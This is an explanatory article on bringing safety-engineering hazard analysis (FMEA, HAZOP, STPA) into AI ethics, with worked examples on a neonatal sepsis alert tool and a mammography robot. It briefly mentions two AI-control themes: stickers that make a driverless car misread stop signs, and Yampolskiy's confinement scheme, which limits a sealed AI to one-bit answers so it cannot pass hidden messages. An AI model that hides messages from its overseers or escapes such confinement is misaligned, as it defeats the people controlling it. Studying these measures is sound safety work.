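# AI Ethics and Safety Engineering: Looking for Harms Before They Happen

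## Hazards, harms and how AI ethics met safety engineering

AI ethics is the study of how people should build and use artificial intelligence. Safety engineering tries to keep aircraft, reactors, medical devices and other dangerous systems from hurting people. Safety engineers do much of their work before a system runs, searching its design for ways it could injure someone and then changing it. In much of AI ethics, by contrast, researchers and courts have documented discrimination or loss of privacy in systems already in use. In recent years some writers, engineers among them, have proposed that ethicists adopt the engineers' methods. Judging that proposal requires knowing how engineers use several words that have looser meanings in ordinary speech.

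### Harm, hazard and risk

Suppose an office building has a flat roof that people can walk onto, with no fence at the edge. The harm is the injury or death of someone who falls. The hazard is the unfenced edge, which is a hazard even when nobody is on the roof and even if nobody ever falls. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so the same edge poses a small risk if one technician visits each spring and a much larger one if the staff eat lunch there. Hazard analysis is a structured search for hazards like this one and for the ways they could lead to harm. Engineers usually do it on the design drawings. A fence would remove the hazard, while a warning sign would only lower the risk, by an amount that depends on who reads it.

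Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, defines a hazard slightly more strictly, as a system state that will lead to a loss when combined with the worst surrounding conditions. Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adopts this definition for AI and explains that it is useful because it directs attention to what a designer can change. An architect, for example, can't control wind or ice but can control the edge.

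*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety engineers start from a list of losses, meaning outcomes they have decided to prevent. These can include discrimination and loss of privacy. An ethical hazard is a hazard that can lead to such harms. One of the paper's examples is a model that American health-care providers used to pick out high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers used each patient's past costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients in the United States spend far less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated how ill they were. The hazard was this choice of stand-in, which existed before the model scored anyone. The developers missed it even though they had explicitly worried about bias.

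Engineers do not promise to prevent all harm. Ibrahim Habli's *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2024) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He asks to whom the risk is unacceptable, and in light of what other considerations. In his view, calculation cannot settle this, and the people who would bear the risk, or representatives they trust, have to take part in the decision.

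People often confuse the names of several fields concerned with harm from machines. AI ethics is about what people ought to do, while machine ethics tries to build machines that make moral judgements. Safety engineering guards against unintended harm, and security against intentional harm. Habli classes unintended harm as an accident or incident and malicious harm as a security event, but he notes that surgery complicates the scheme because surgeons cut on purpose and for good reason. McDermid (2025), in *AI Safety and Security*, dates safety engineering to the 1950s and cyber security to the 1960s and finds that the two are still poorly integrated. Yet they overlap. For example, someone who puts small stickers on a stop sign can make a driverless car misread it and crash.

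AI ethics also covers more than preventing harm, so a hazard analysis could do at most part of an ethicist's job. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* warns against framing the subject entirely as risk, partly because some moral considerations have nothing to do with consequences and partly because some bad consequences have already happened.

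### Two questions

Proposals to bring safety engineering into ethics tend to combine the claim that people who look for discrimination or deception should use engineers' procedures with the claim that they should act before harm occurs instead of after it. Neither claim implies the other, and in practice people do both, either or neither.

Safety engineering includes both analyzing hazards during design and investigating accidents after harm has occurred. Engineers use the findings of investigations in later designs, which is the point of an aviation saying quoted by Kroll and colleagues, that "checklists are written in blood". In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, named the test driver's failure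 to watch the road as the probable cause. According to Dobbe, the board also faulted Uber for its risk assessment, its oversight of drivers and its lack of adequate safeguards against drivers coming to trust the automation too much.

People outside engineering also act both before and after harm occurs. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, Roman Yampolskiy (2013) proposed review boards for AI research like those that vet medical studies. Experts would decide whether each proposal might lead to a general AI, and such projects could lose their funding or be banned. These boards would act before harm, but without engineering analysis. The precautionary principle, which holds that lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection, also does not specify how to look for the harm. Courts mostly act afterwards. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to detect benefit and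 tax fraud by building risk profiles of people. In 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that SyRI and the legislation behind it were unlawful because they violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

A bow-tie diagram can also cover both preventing an unwanted event and limiting its damage. Analysts put the event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. They then add preventive controls between the causes and the event, and reactive controls between the event and the consequences. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) sketches one for a chatbot that produces toxic text. More adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke such text, goes on the left, and measures that limit the damage once it has appeared go on the right.

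Whether ethicists should act early is a separate question from whether they should use engineers' methods, and a person can accept one idea without the other. Someone can agree that ethicists should act early but doubt that engineers' methods suit them. It is also possible to think most ethical harms are impossible to foresee and still want ethicists to investigate them afterwards, as engineers investigate a crash.

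### How the fields met

By the late 1940s, engineers were tabulating the ways single components can fail, a practice that became failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). System safety followed in aviation and aerospace in the 1950s. According to Dobbe, engineers turned to it when their systems had become too complex for accidents to be understood as chains of events. Accidents could arise from the way machines, operators and institutions interact, even when every part worked to specification. HAZOP, which searches whole processes for deviations, and Leveson's STPA, which searches them for unsafe control actions, belong to the same tradition.

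The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, show what investigators can miss if they look only at components. They would find faulty sensors and badly designed automation. The US House of Representatives also found financial pressure to compete with an Airbus model, mistaken assumptions about how pilots would perform, concealment at Boeing, and Boeing's excessive influence over its regulator.

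Fearnley and colleagues explain why engineers mostly considered only physical harm. System safety spread through the nuclear, aviation and similar industries between the 1950s and the 1980s, when systems followed fixed rules, served one domain and had few links to one another. These systems could kill people but had little power to reshape a society, so a narrow list of losses worked reasonably well.

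*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI ethics to the ethics of technology and the social study of science, with safety engineering in the background, and dates its consolidation as a field to the mid-2010s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places the first publications on machine ethics in the early 2000s and the first conference on AI ethics in 2012. It calls the years from about 2015 to 2020 the era of "AI Principles", when organisations issued lists of high-level principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. The field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT, began in 2018. Researchers also audited deployed systems for bias in this period, though Dobbe still described the auditing of AI systems as in its infancy in 2022.

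Meanwhile another community took the name "AI safety". It concentrated at first on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, and on the risks of future systems. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers focused on injustice and tangible harms, while the safety papers mainly tried to anticipate risks from what AI systems may become able to do. By their count, 95.4% of all the papers did not engage substantially with the other field. The exact figure deserves some caution because a language model sorted the papers, and its agreement with their own scores was at first only moderate (0.48 and 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and revised some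 of their judgements, so the later figures are not an independent check. The gap itself is not in much doubt, as *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, also found the two groups tightly clustered and only weakly connected.

This history helps explain why people treat the two questions as one. In AI, the "safety" community looks ahead, while the "ethics" community has more often looked at damage already done, so a call for ethics to learn from safety sounds like a call to look for harms earlier. But the safety community in these studies is not the safety-engineering profession. Kroll and colleagues complain that most AI safety research focuses on components, with better models, more benchmarks or added filters, and so neglects what safety engineers learned about whole systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025),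 in *What Is AI Safety?*, object to the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. They would count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy.

### Yampolskiy's case against machine ethics

The paper in which Yampolskiy proposed his review boards, subtitled "Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach", argues against giving machines a moral code. This is narrower than arguing that ethics should adopt hazard analysis, though the paper is easy to read that way. Yampolskiy observed that most work on machine ethics consisted of philosophers debating which code to install, whether Kantian, utilitarian or religious. He thought no code could satisfy humanity as a whole because ethical norms differ between people. Even a machine that matched human moral performance, he argued, would have human lapses, which nobody should accept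 from a product. He concluded that we need machines to be "inherently safe and law abiding", and that none should be a Full Ethical Agent, the literature's term for a machine that reasons about right and wrong for itself.

His programme for "AI safety engineering" follows from this. It includes confinement, which means keeping a powerful AI sealed off and asking it only questions that a person could have answered unaided. For example, a scientist with two equally promising cancer treatments, each needing three years of work, might ask which to try first. The one-bit answer leaves little room for a hidden message, and at worst the scientist loses time. He also challenges the field to build self-improving systems in which every generation supplies a proof of its own safety that outsiders can check.

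In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Yampolskiy described the difference in terms of product design. The safety engineer thinks about product liability and asks whether the system strictly follows its formal specification. A drone has to make an ethical decision if it picks its own targets, but not if it finds candidates and waits for a person to decide. Muehlhauser replied that the two approaches complement each other. He said engineering constraints may be enough for limited systems, but a fully autonomous machine with general intelligence would have to want what we want. Yampolskiy granted that safety engineering works only on systems that are not fully autonomous. He argued that nobody should build fully autonomous ones, although he did not expect to persuade the world and saw no option that was permanently safe.

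All of this concerns what to put into a machine, whether a capacity for moral judgement or limits. Yampolskiy offered no list of losses and no procedure for finding the states that lead to them. Even if his argument is right, it would not help us find out whether a fraud detector will treat people unfairly. SyRI produced risk profiles and was not built to make moral judgements, but the court still found a breach of human rights. A program can also hurt people by doing exactly what its specification requires. Dobbe quotes Leveson's judgement that nearly all the serious accidents involving software over some twenty years came from flawed requirements rather than coding errors.

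### Dobbe's case for system safety

Dobbe, who works on technology policy at Delft University of Technology, takes up the problem that Yampolskiy left alone. He argues that safety and other values, including fairness, are properties of a whole arrangement of software, people and institutions. Predictive policing is his first example. Developers can adjust a crime-prediction model until its outputs pass a fairness test, but police officers still use their discretion as before and make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. Those arrests become training data for the next model. No adjustment inside the model breaks this loop. An analyst may notice it by defining the system to include where the data come from and how officers use the predictions.

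Dobbe then borrows a test from control engineering. Whoever controls a process, whether a person or a program, needs a goal that includes safety limits, the power to affect the process, a way to observe its state, and a reasonably accurate model of how it behaves. He applies the test to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The Dutch data protection authority found that officials had used a risk-classification system. Many families went deep into debt, some lost their homes, and there were suicides. In his reading, the system observed the wrong things because it used illegitimate inputs, and it had no safeguards and no model of what a false accusation does to a household. He argues that if the designers had modelled how an error affects a family, they would have seen the need to limit the system's use and provide a proper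 route of appeal.

Dobbe's diagnosis is persuasive, but he made it after the event. It shows that the harm fits the engineers' categories, though it leaves open whether an analyst would have identified the harm before launch. The health-care model gives some reason for doubt, since its developers were looking for bias. Dobbe himself thinks it naive to expect the methods to transfer easily to AI, whose flexibility makes it hard to say in advance what a system should never do. He also points out that any formal model of a system fixes power relations in place, so the people at risk need to take part in the modelling. He returned to the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, and Kroll and colleagues make a closely related case.

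### Can safety engineering stretch to intangible harms?

Safety engineers themselves have been less sure. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, writing in a newsletter for the safety-critical systems profession, asked whether their colleagues could realistically take on moral, social and political harms. They set out six scenarios:

- generated fake news erodes confidence in independent regulators;
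- a sentencing system gives racially biased recommendations;
- a driverless car misreads stop signs and crashes;
- a clinical support system weakens trust in doctors' judgement;
- a health-screening system does as well as existing services overall and worse for patients with dark skin;
- generated content on social media undermines confidence in an election.

They then compared five possible scopes for AI safety.

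| Scope | What counts | Scenarios included |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | Ethical, legal, social, political and economic harm | All six |
| Traditional | Physical and psychological harm to people; physical damage to property and the environment | Stop signs |
| Refined | The traditional list, plus other harms whose final outcome is physical, psychological or environmental | Stop signs, screening |
| Direct causation | The refined list, plus other harms that directly cause such an outcome | Stop signs, screening, trust in doctors |
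| Comprehensive | The direct-causation list, plus other harms as indirect or background causes | Those three and fake news; possibly sentencing and the election |

Habli and McDermid thought the broad scope might overwhelm current methods and the traditional one left out too much. They favoured a third, in which engineers keep their existing list of final harms and treat misinformation or unfairness as something that can contribute to them. In the sentencing case, a defendant who gets a harsher sentence because of race is wronged whether or not an injury follows, but under this scope the case only "might be relevant". They also raised harms in the making of AI, such as poor working conditions for the people who label data, which a judgement that a system is "safe enough to use" would not cover. They left open whether safety engineering should widen or a new profession should form.

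A year later both men joined Fearnley and colleagues in giving a firmer answer. The group proposed adding psychological harm to the engineers' list as a harm in its own right and leaving out systemic harms, such as entrenched discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms. Systemic harms build up slowly and depend on politics, culture and economics, so an assessor can hardly identify them, let alone estimate them. Safety would also lose its definition as a discipline if it took on every undesirable outcome. Under this division, "safe AI" limits physical and psychological harm, while "ethical AI" also covers social, moral, cultural, political and economic harm. Much of what AI ethicists study therefore falls outside the safety engineer's assessment.

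Dobbe and the York group differ partly because they have different procedures in mind. A conventional risk assessment needs estimates of how likely and how severe a harm would be, and nobody has these for systemic harm. Dobbe follows Leveson in turning a hazard into a constraint, a rule that the system must never enter a particular state, which doesn't require a probability. For example, a benefits office could forbid stopping a family's payments based on a risk score alone, even if it didn't know how often this would otherwise happen. Such a rule is much harder to write for falling confidence in elections, because no single designer controls the system and nobody can say which state to forbid.

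## How engineers look for hazards before a system is used

Analysts who score risks and analysts who write rules can notice different things in the same system. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) analysed a tool simple enough to show this in detail. Researchers in the Netherlands are designing it to detect late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection that begins some days after birth, in preterm infants. The tool uses linear regression, a basic statistical technique, to estimate how likely an infant is to have sepsis before any clinician suspects it. When the estimate is high, the tool alerts clinicians so that they can test early and treat the infant in time. The clinicians make the final decisions.

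Rismani and colleagues applied only STPA to this tool. The FMEA and HAZOP entries that follow are hypothetical, including all the scores.

### FMEA: scoring the ways a part can fail

In a failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the parts of a system and works out how each one could fail. For every failure, the team records the likely effect, the possible causes and any existing check that would catch it. The sepsis tool has a feed that brings in patient data, a model that turns the data into an estimate, and an alarm that reaches the ward. The feed could stop, or the model could give a low estimate for an infant who is falling ill.

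The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect would be. Occurrence is how often the team expects the failure to happen. Detection is how hard it would be to catch the failure before it does damage, so a 10 means almost certainly nobody would notice. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and starts with the failures with the highest numbers.

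| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Low estimate for an infant with sepsis | Treatment starts late and the infant may die | 10 | 3 | 4 | 120 |
| Model | High estimate for a healthy infant | The infant has a needless blood test | 4 | 8 | 4 | 128 |
| Data feed | The feed stops and the tool keeps using old readings | Nobody learns that the infant is getting worse | 9 | 2 | 6 | 108 |

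By these numbers, the team should deal with false alarms before missed infections. Few people would accept that, and the mistake is in multiplying the severity scores. A severity of 10 means "the infant may die" and a severity of 4 means "the infant has a needless test". The scores rank these outcomes but don't measure how much worse one is than the other. Multiplying them makes sense only if a possible death is exactly two and a half times as bad as an unnecessary blood test, and nobody on the team agreed to that when they filled in the table.

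Small disagreements over scores also affect the ranking more than they should. If the team had given missed infections a 4 for occurrence instead of a 3, the priority number would be 160 and the order would reverse. Nobody can say which score is right, because the tool hasn't been used on a ward yet. A team can repair the ranking by looking at severity first and deciding that it must deal with any failure that could kill, whatever its priority number, but this is closer to writing a rule than to calculating a risk.

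Nurses and doctors who have answered twenty false alarms may ignore the next alarm, even if it is real. False alarms would then cause missed infections, but the priority number does not capture this effect because the FMEA scores the two problems separately. Rismani and colleagues describe more generally how harm can come from an accumulation of issues, each of which looked minor to the person responsible for one component.

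FMEA works best on failures like the stopped data feed, where a part does not do its job and someone must consider in advance who will notice. A team that goes through the parts one by one is unlikely to forget the feed, but it can more easily overlook harm that occurs when every part works as intended.

### HAZOP: asking how a function could go differently

A HAZOP team starts from what a function should do and looks for ways it could deviate from that. Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, describe the technique as structured team brainstorming that dates from the 1960s. The team applies a standard list of guide words, such as MORE, LESS and REVERSE, to the function. For each deviation that makes sense, it records a cause, a consequence and a safeguard.

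Suppose the sepsis alarm is meant to alert the clinician in charge of an infant as soon as the infant's estimate passes a threshold. Part of the team's worksheet might look like this.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NO | No alert when the estimate passes the threshold | The link to the ward's pagers is down | Testing waits until someone sees symptoms | The tool sends a regular test signal, and the ward hears an alert if it stops |
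| MORE | Far more alerts than the ward expected | The threshold is too low for this ward | Needless blood tests; staff stop responding | Staff review the alert rate every week |
| LESS | Too few alerts for the smallest infants | The training data contain few of them | Missed infections in the infants most at risk | Developers compare miss rates by birth weight |
| LATE | Alerts come only after doctors already suspect sepsis | The model learned from signs of the doctors' own suspicion | The tool gains no time | Developers remove data that reflect suspicion |
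| OTHER THAN | The alert goes to someone who isn't treating the infant | An out-of-date staff list | The right clinician does not know; a stranger sees medical data | The tool checks the list at every shift change |

The cause in the LATE row comes from the STPA that Rismani and colleagues did. They noticed that the people preparing the data could choose clinical variables that already contain information about a doctor's suspicion. For example, if one variable were whether a doctor had ordered a blood test, the model would learn that infants with a test on order often have sepsis. It would look very accurate in testing, because the data partly contained the answer, but it would be of little use on the ward. An FMEA team asking how the model could fail might miss this problem, since the model would do well on the usual measures of accuracy. A HAZOP team asking what would happen if the alert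 came late would be more likely to find it.

The guide words only prompt people to think. Someone on the team still has to come up with the out-of-date staff list and recognise that a stranger seeing an infant's medical data is a harm. A team looking for injuries could work through the same row, write down that the right clinician would not know, and stop there. Some researchers have adapted HAZOP so that teams deliberately look for ethical hazards.

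### STPA and the idea that accidents come from poor control

Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in *STPA Handbook* that FMEA and HAZOP are seriously limited because they predate most software. They say these methods are based on decomposition, in which an analyst divides a system into parts, studies each part alone and combines the results. Decomposition works for calculating the weight of an aircraft, which is the sum of the weights of its parts. It works for safety only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that an analyst can examine two parts at a time. Electromechanical machines came close to meeting these conditions, but software and people mostly do not.

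The Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft, was lost even though its sensors, engines and software all worked as designed. It used descent engines to slow down, and its software had to shut them off as soon as sensors on the legs detected contact with the ground. Engineers expected the sensors to give a false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent, but nobody had written this into the software requirements. The programmers also made the software start checking the sensors earlier than planned, to spread the load on the processor. The software treated the false signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

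STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP, which treats accidents like this as failures of control. Its basic unit is a loop between a controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, and the process it controls. As in the test that Dobbe applied to the Dutch benefits scandal, the controller takes control actions, receives feedback and has a process model, meaning its beliefs about the state of the process. It also has a control algorithm, which is how it decides what to do given those beliefs. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) applies this loop to the lander. The feedback was a touchdown signal in mid-air, the process model wrongly had the spacecraft on the ground, and the resulting control action was to switch off the thrusters. An analyst who sees the accident this way looks for ways to correct the belief, such as requiring a second source of information about altitude.

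A smaller case from the handbook shows why analysts study the loop. At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals of a flight simulator kept breaking, although the same pedals held up in real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as the aircraft stops, but the simulator's software didn't reproduce this. Without that feedback, pilots braked harder and longer. The best solution was to change the software rather than blame the pilots or buy stronger pedals.

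### STPA on the sepsis tool

An analyst begins an STPA by listing losses. Rismani and colleagues define a loss as what happens when someone disregards or violates a value held by a stakeholder, who can be anyone the system affects. For the sepsis tool they listed four: death or injury of an infant, loss of time, loss of the responsible doctor's reputation, and loss of patient privacy. Because the definition is based on what people value, the list can include privacy as well as injury, and the analyst traces both back through the system in the same way.

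Next the analyst draws a boundary around the part of the system that someone involved can control, and lists the hazards within it. Rismani and colleagues drew three boundaries for the sepsis tool, around data collection and processing, model development and evaluation, and the model's use on the ward. One hazard in development is that the model fails to meet its accuracy requirements, which could lead to an infant's death. Another is that nobody can interpret its output, which threatens both the infant and the doctor's credibility. On the ward, the hazard is that a clinician misdiagnoses an infant.

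The analyst then draws a control diagram for each boundary, with the controllers that have the most authority at the top. Drawing it requires deciding who has authority over whom, which people could otherwise leave vague. If doctors may ignore the tool, they sit above it, and its alarm is feedback that helps them decide. If the hospital requires them to act on every alarm, the tool constrains them, and its alarm is a control action. The software is the same in both cases, but in the second, a false alarm leads directly to the patient getting a needle, and a doctor who disagrees has no authority to stop it.

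With the diagram finished, the analyst considers how each control action could lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways: the controller fails to take the action; takes it when it is unsafe; takes it too early, too late or out of sequence; or stops it too soon or continues it for too long. The analyst describes each unsafe control action in five parts. For example, the doctor (the source) does not give (the type) an order for a blood test (the control action) when the tool has raised a correct alarm but the infant still looks well (the context), so the doctor misses the infection (the link to a hazard). The context matters because not ordering a test is safe for a healthy infant. Continuing an action for too long applies to a course of antibiotics but not to a single test.

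Rismani and colleagues found that unsafe control actions in AI systems fell into three groups. Some come from malfunctions, like a false alarm that misleads a doctor. Others come from poor design decisions or misuse, such as choosing variables that leak a doctor's suspicion. The rest come from poor communication, as when developers receive the wrong safety requirements or have no time to meet them before a launch. A team that analyzed only the model could find the malfunctions and perhaps the badly chosen variables, but would be unlikely to discover that developers had too little time.

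Finally, the analyst works out loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would take the unsafe action. The doctor might not understand what set off the alarm, and so order the wrong test or reach the wrong diagnosis. The model's builders might have no way to tell the data collectors that something was missing, since the two groups often work separately and at different times. Rismani and colleagues found such missing links between teams in all three systems they studied. New practitioners often get stuck at this step. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4*, proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly to guide them and partly to help reviewers find gaps. This suggests that even trained analysts cannot easily tell when a list of scenarios is complete.

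Each scenario leads to a safety requirement. For the sepsis tool, such requirements might include:

- every alarm shows the readings that raised the estimate;
- the tool shows no estimate when its data are more than a set number of minutes old;
- developers exclude any variable that records what doctors suspected;
- only staff treating an infant can see that infant's estimate.

These rules, like the constraints Dobbe favours, do not require probabilities. An FMEA team would have needed an occurrence score for a privacy breach before deciding whether it deserved attention.

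### PHASE: adapting STPA to AI systems

Rismani and colleagues used their experience with the sepsis tool and two other systems to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). It is meant for people with no training in system safety and includes examples of boundaries and hazards for AI systems. The researchers found that the four steps of STPA needed few changes, even though the three systems differed greatly.

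| System | How it works | Losses in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | Linear regression; clinicians decide | Life or injury; time; the doctor's reputation; privacy |
| Insulin dosing for people with diabetes | Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its actions; no person approves each dose | Life or injury; quality of life, including comfort and autonomy; efficiency; money |
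| Storyboarding for video | An image generator that responds to an artist's written prompts | Creativity; diversity; accessibility; efficiency; quality; reputation |

They sorted the losses into three classes. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones of life, injury, property and environmental damage. Performance-related losses include lost time, money and reputation. Sociotechnical losses cover other harms to individuals and groups, such as loss of privacy, autonomy or diversity. The image generator has no safety-critical losses, so an engineer using only the traditional list would have had nothing to analyse. With the wider definition, the analysis could include a badly set filter that lets harmful images through, and a safety reviewer without enough time to check the training data before launch.

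The wider definition does not specify which values an analyst should list. Rismani and colleagues recommend taking losses from existing catalogues of AI harms, from regulation and from work with affected communities, and they say they needed the existing literature to think of sociotechnical hazards. Without such prompting, an analyst can omit important values. The sepsis list includes the doctor's reputation but not unfair treatment. If the tool missed more infections among infants of one ethnic group, the analysis would count each missed infection as a threat to life, but nothing in the list would lead anyone to compare the groups. By contrast, the developers of the health-care model that underestimated the needs of Black patients did have bias in mind.

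The evidence for PHASE is thin. The lead author did the analyses, and the co-authors, who all worked in the Global North and mostly had technical backgrounds, reviewed them. The lead author held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants for the image generator, while the sepsis tool analysis drew on a preliminary meeting with the tool's developer and a data scientist, and on a published article. Four graduate students then piloted an early draft of the guideline, and their comments made it clearer. Nobody compared the hazards found with PHASE to those found by another method, or to harms that appeared later. So the paper shows that STPA can express ethical harms in AI systems, but not that people who use PHASE will find more of them. Interviews and trials with working practitioners give more direct evidence on that question.

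The paper acknowledges other limits. STPA describes every relationship as control and feedback, which fits a pump better than two doctors reaching a decision together or colleagues influencing one another. Analysts have to make value judgements throughout, so their own views shape the result. The analysis takes time and expertise, and a company could use a poor one to give the false impression that it had looked thoroughly for hazards.

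### What each method finds and misses

Leveson and Thomas's handbook claims that in every evaluation STPA found all the causal scenarios that traditional methods found and many more, often involving software or no failure at all, and at much lower cost. It also reports cases in which analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found the cause. That result is impressive if the details hold up. But Leveson created the method, the handbook deliberately omits references, and for the comparisons it points readers to presentations at MIT's STPA workshops. Someone who prefers one method will also often put more thought into it when comparing it with another. The claim about cost seems to conflict with the warning in PHASE about expertise and time, though PHASE is comparing against doing no such analysis, not against doing an FMEA.

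Slides hosted by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, sort the methods more neatly by what they can find. FMEA finds failures, both dangerous and harmless. HAZOP, STPA and several other methods can find accidents that involve a failure, but according to the slides, only STPA can find accidents that don't. This is probably unfair to HAZOP. Leveson and Thomas themselves note that HAZOP works with deviations instead of failures, and an alarm that comes too late because of badly chosen variables is a deviation even though nothing is broken.

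Stefanakos and colleagues used two of these approaches on MammoBot, a prototype two-armed robot that supports patients who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions a mammogram requires. Radiographers can't hold these patients because of the radiation. The researchers first mapped the procedure with clinicians, roboticists and representatives of a spinal injuries charity. They then applied SHARD, a descendant of HAZOP for computer systems, and STPA, but not FMEA or the original HAZOP.

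SHARD's five guide words are omission, commission, early, late and value. A group that included radiographers, engineers and lawyers applied them to each action and decision in the procedure. When the robot checks for faults, omission means missing a real fault, which the group rated High. Commission means reporting a fault that does not exist and stopping unnecessarily, which they rated Annoyance, the lowest of four levels. These deviations closely resemble the missed infection and the false alarm in the sepsis example. The missed fault ranks above the false report, as most people would want, because the group ranked the consequences directly instead of multiplying scores. But they did not estimate frequency, so their table cannot show whether a common Medium hazard deserves more work than a rare High one.

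For the STPA they considered only human actions. They identified 35 unsafe control actions by radiographers and patients, and seven common errors that could occur anywhere in the procedure, such as trusting the automation too much. A radiographer might approve the patient's posture before she has stopped moving, or carry on without noticing that she is in distress. A patient might flinch when the arms move, or be unable to say that something hurts. Radiographers' mistakes tended to involve timing, attention and reading the system's state, while patients' mistakes came from discomfort, movement or difficulty communicating, so the two groups needed different safeguards.

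The findings led the researchers to make all 19 of the original requirements stricter: ten because of SHARD alone, four because of STPA alone and five because of both. The researchers also wrote eight new requirements, three from SHARD, three from STPA and two from both. One requires the X-ray to stay locked until the patient's posture is stable, the robot's arms are still, the patient has assented and the radiographer has confirmed, all at the same time.

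Stefanakos and colleagues conclude that combining the methods revealed hazards that either one alone would probably have missed. This is hard to judge because they limited STPA to human actions and left out the technical faults that SHARD had already covered, so the two lists would have differed even if either method could have found every hazard. STPA normally covers machine controllers too, as it does with the lander, and SHARD also found human mistakes, including a rushed confirmation that the patient is fine. The study does show that many hazards came from ordinary people doing reasonable things at the wrong moment, and that both methods can find these hazards at the design stage. The researchers worked from a model of the procedure and have not yet tested the refined design with patients, so it is unknown whether the new requirements will prevent injuries.

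The study is weaker on ethical harm. Using guide words, the group found some rather serious situations, but had to class them as Annoyance because the scale has no other level for non-physical effects. In one, the robot fails to release a patient when it should, so she stays immobilised while her discomfort and fatigue grow. In another, a patient has to come back, with the anxiety that this brings, because someone checked the image too late. Stefanakos and colleagues acknowledge that non-physical harm can include violations of dignity, autonomy and privacy, and they plan a richer scale.

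Engineers can combine these methods. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) looked at nuclear power, aviation, cyber security, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine fixed requirements for unacceptable events with probability estimates for everything else. They think AI should do the same, but they doubt that developers can yet give firm guarantees about advanced models, because nobody designs a model's inner workings by hand. Rismani and colleagues had a similar problem when drawing the boundaries for their analysis. Developers control a model's data and architecture but not what it learns, and an analyst can only draw a useful boundary around something that someone controls.

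### Designing the hazard out

Finding a hazard is only useful if someone then changes the design, and engineers largely agree on which changes to try first. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the safety literature and groups them as inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. In practice, these groups give an order of preference in which engineers first try to remove the hazard or else reduce it, then add margins and barriers, then make sure the system fails safely, and rely on instructions and warnings last. Following this order before a system is in use is a precautionary approach.

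Inherently safe design removes a danger instead of containing it. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) gives the example of using fireproof materials, which engineers consider better than using flammable ones and keeping the temperature low. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) also counts a design as inherently safe if it reduces a hazard until its consequences are tolerable. An ethical example is the robot MammoBot, which tracks the patient's position with thermal sensors because its designers wanted to avoid collecting camera images that could identify her and that a hacker could steal. The robot still keeps a profile of the patient and a log of each session, so other threats to privacy still have to be managed.

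Design changes can reduce the sepsis tool's hazards in similar ways. If the developers leave out variables that reflect a doctor's suspicion, the model can't learn from them. If the tool stores no names with its estimates, a leak does less damage. The greatest danger is that a doctor will decide not to test a sick infant because the estimate is low. Designers could reduce this danger by having the tool raise alarms but never display a reassuring score. Some danger would remain, because a doctor who has come to trust the alarm may also be reassured when it doesn't sound.

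Engineers deliberately build in safety reserves. A bridge with a safety factor of 2, for example, can carry twice the greatest load its builders expect. Hansson dates the term to the middle of the nineteenth century and writes that, according to standard accounts, safety factors compensate for heavier loads than expected, weaker materials, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can sometimes put probabilities on the first two but not on the others, because a calculation can hardly include the chance that it is itself wrong. Hansson uses this difference to distinguish risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't, and argues that safe design has to deal with both.

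A safety margin for the sepsis tool would be an alarm threshold set lower than the best one found in testing, in case the model does worse on the ward than in the laboratory. This would catch more infections, but healthy infants, who have little blood to spare, would get more needle sticks, and tired staff would have more false alarms to ignore. Extra steel in a bridge mostly costs money, but here more protection against one harm means less against another. Many ethical hazards probably involve the same tradeoff. For example, a fraud detector that accuses fewer innocent people will, other things being equal, miss more fraud.

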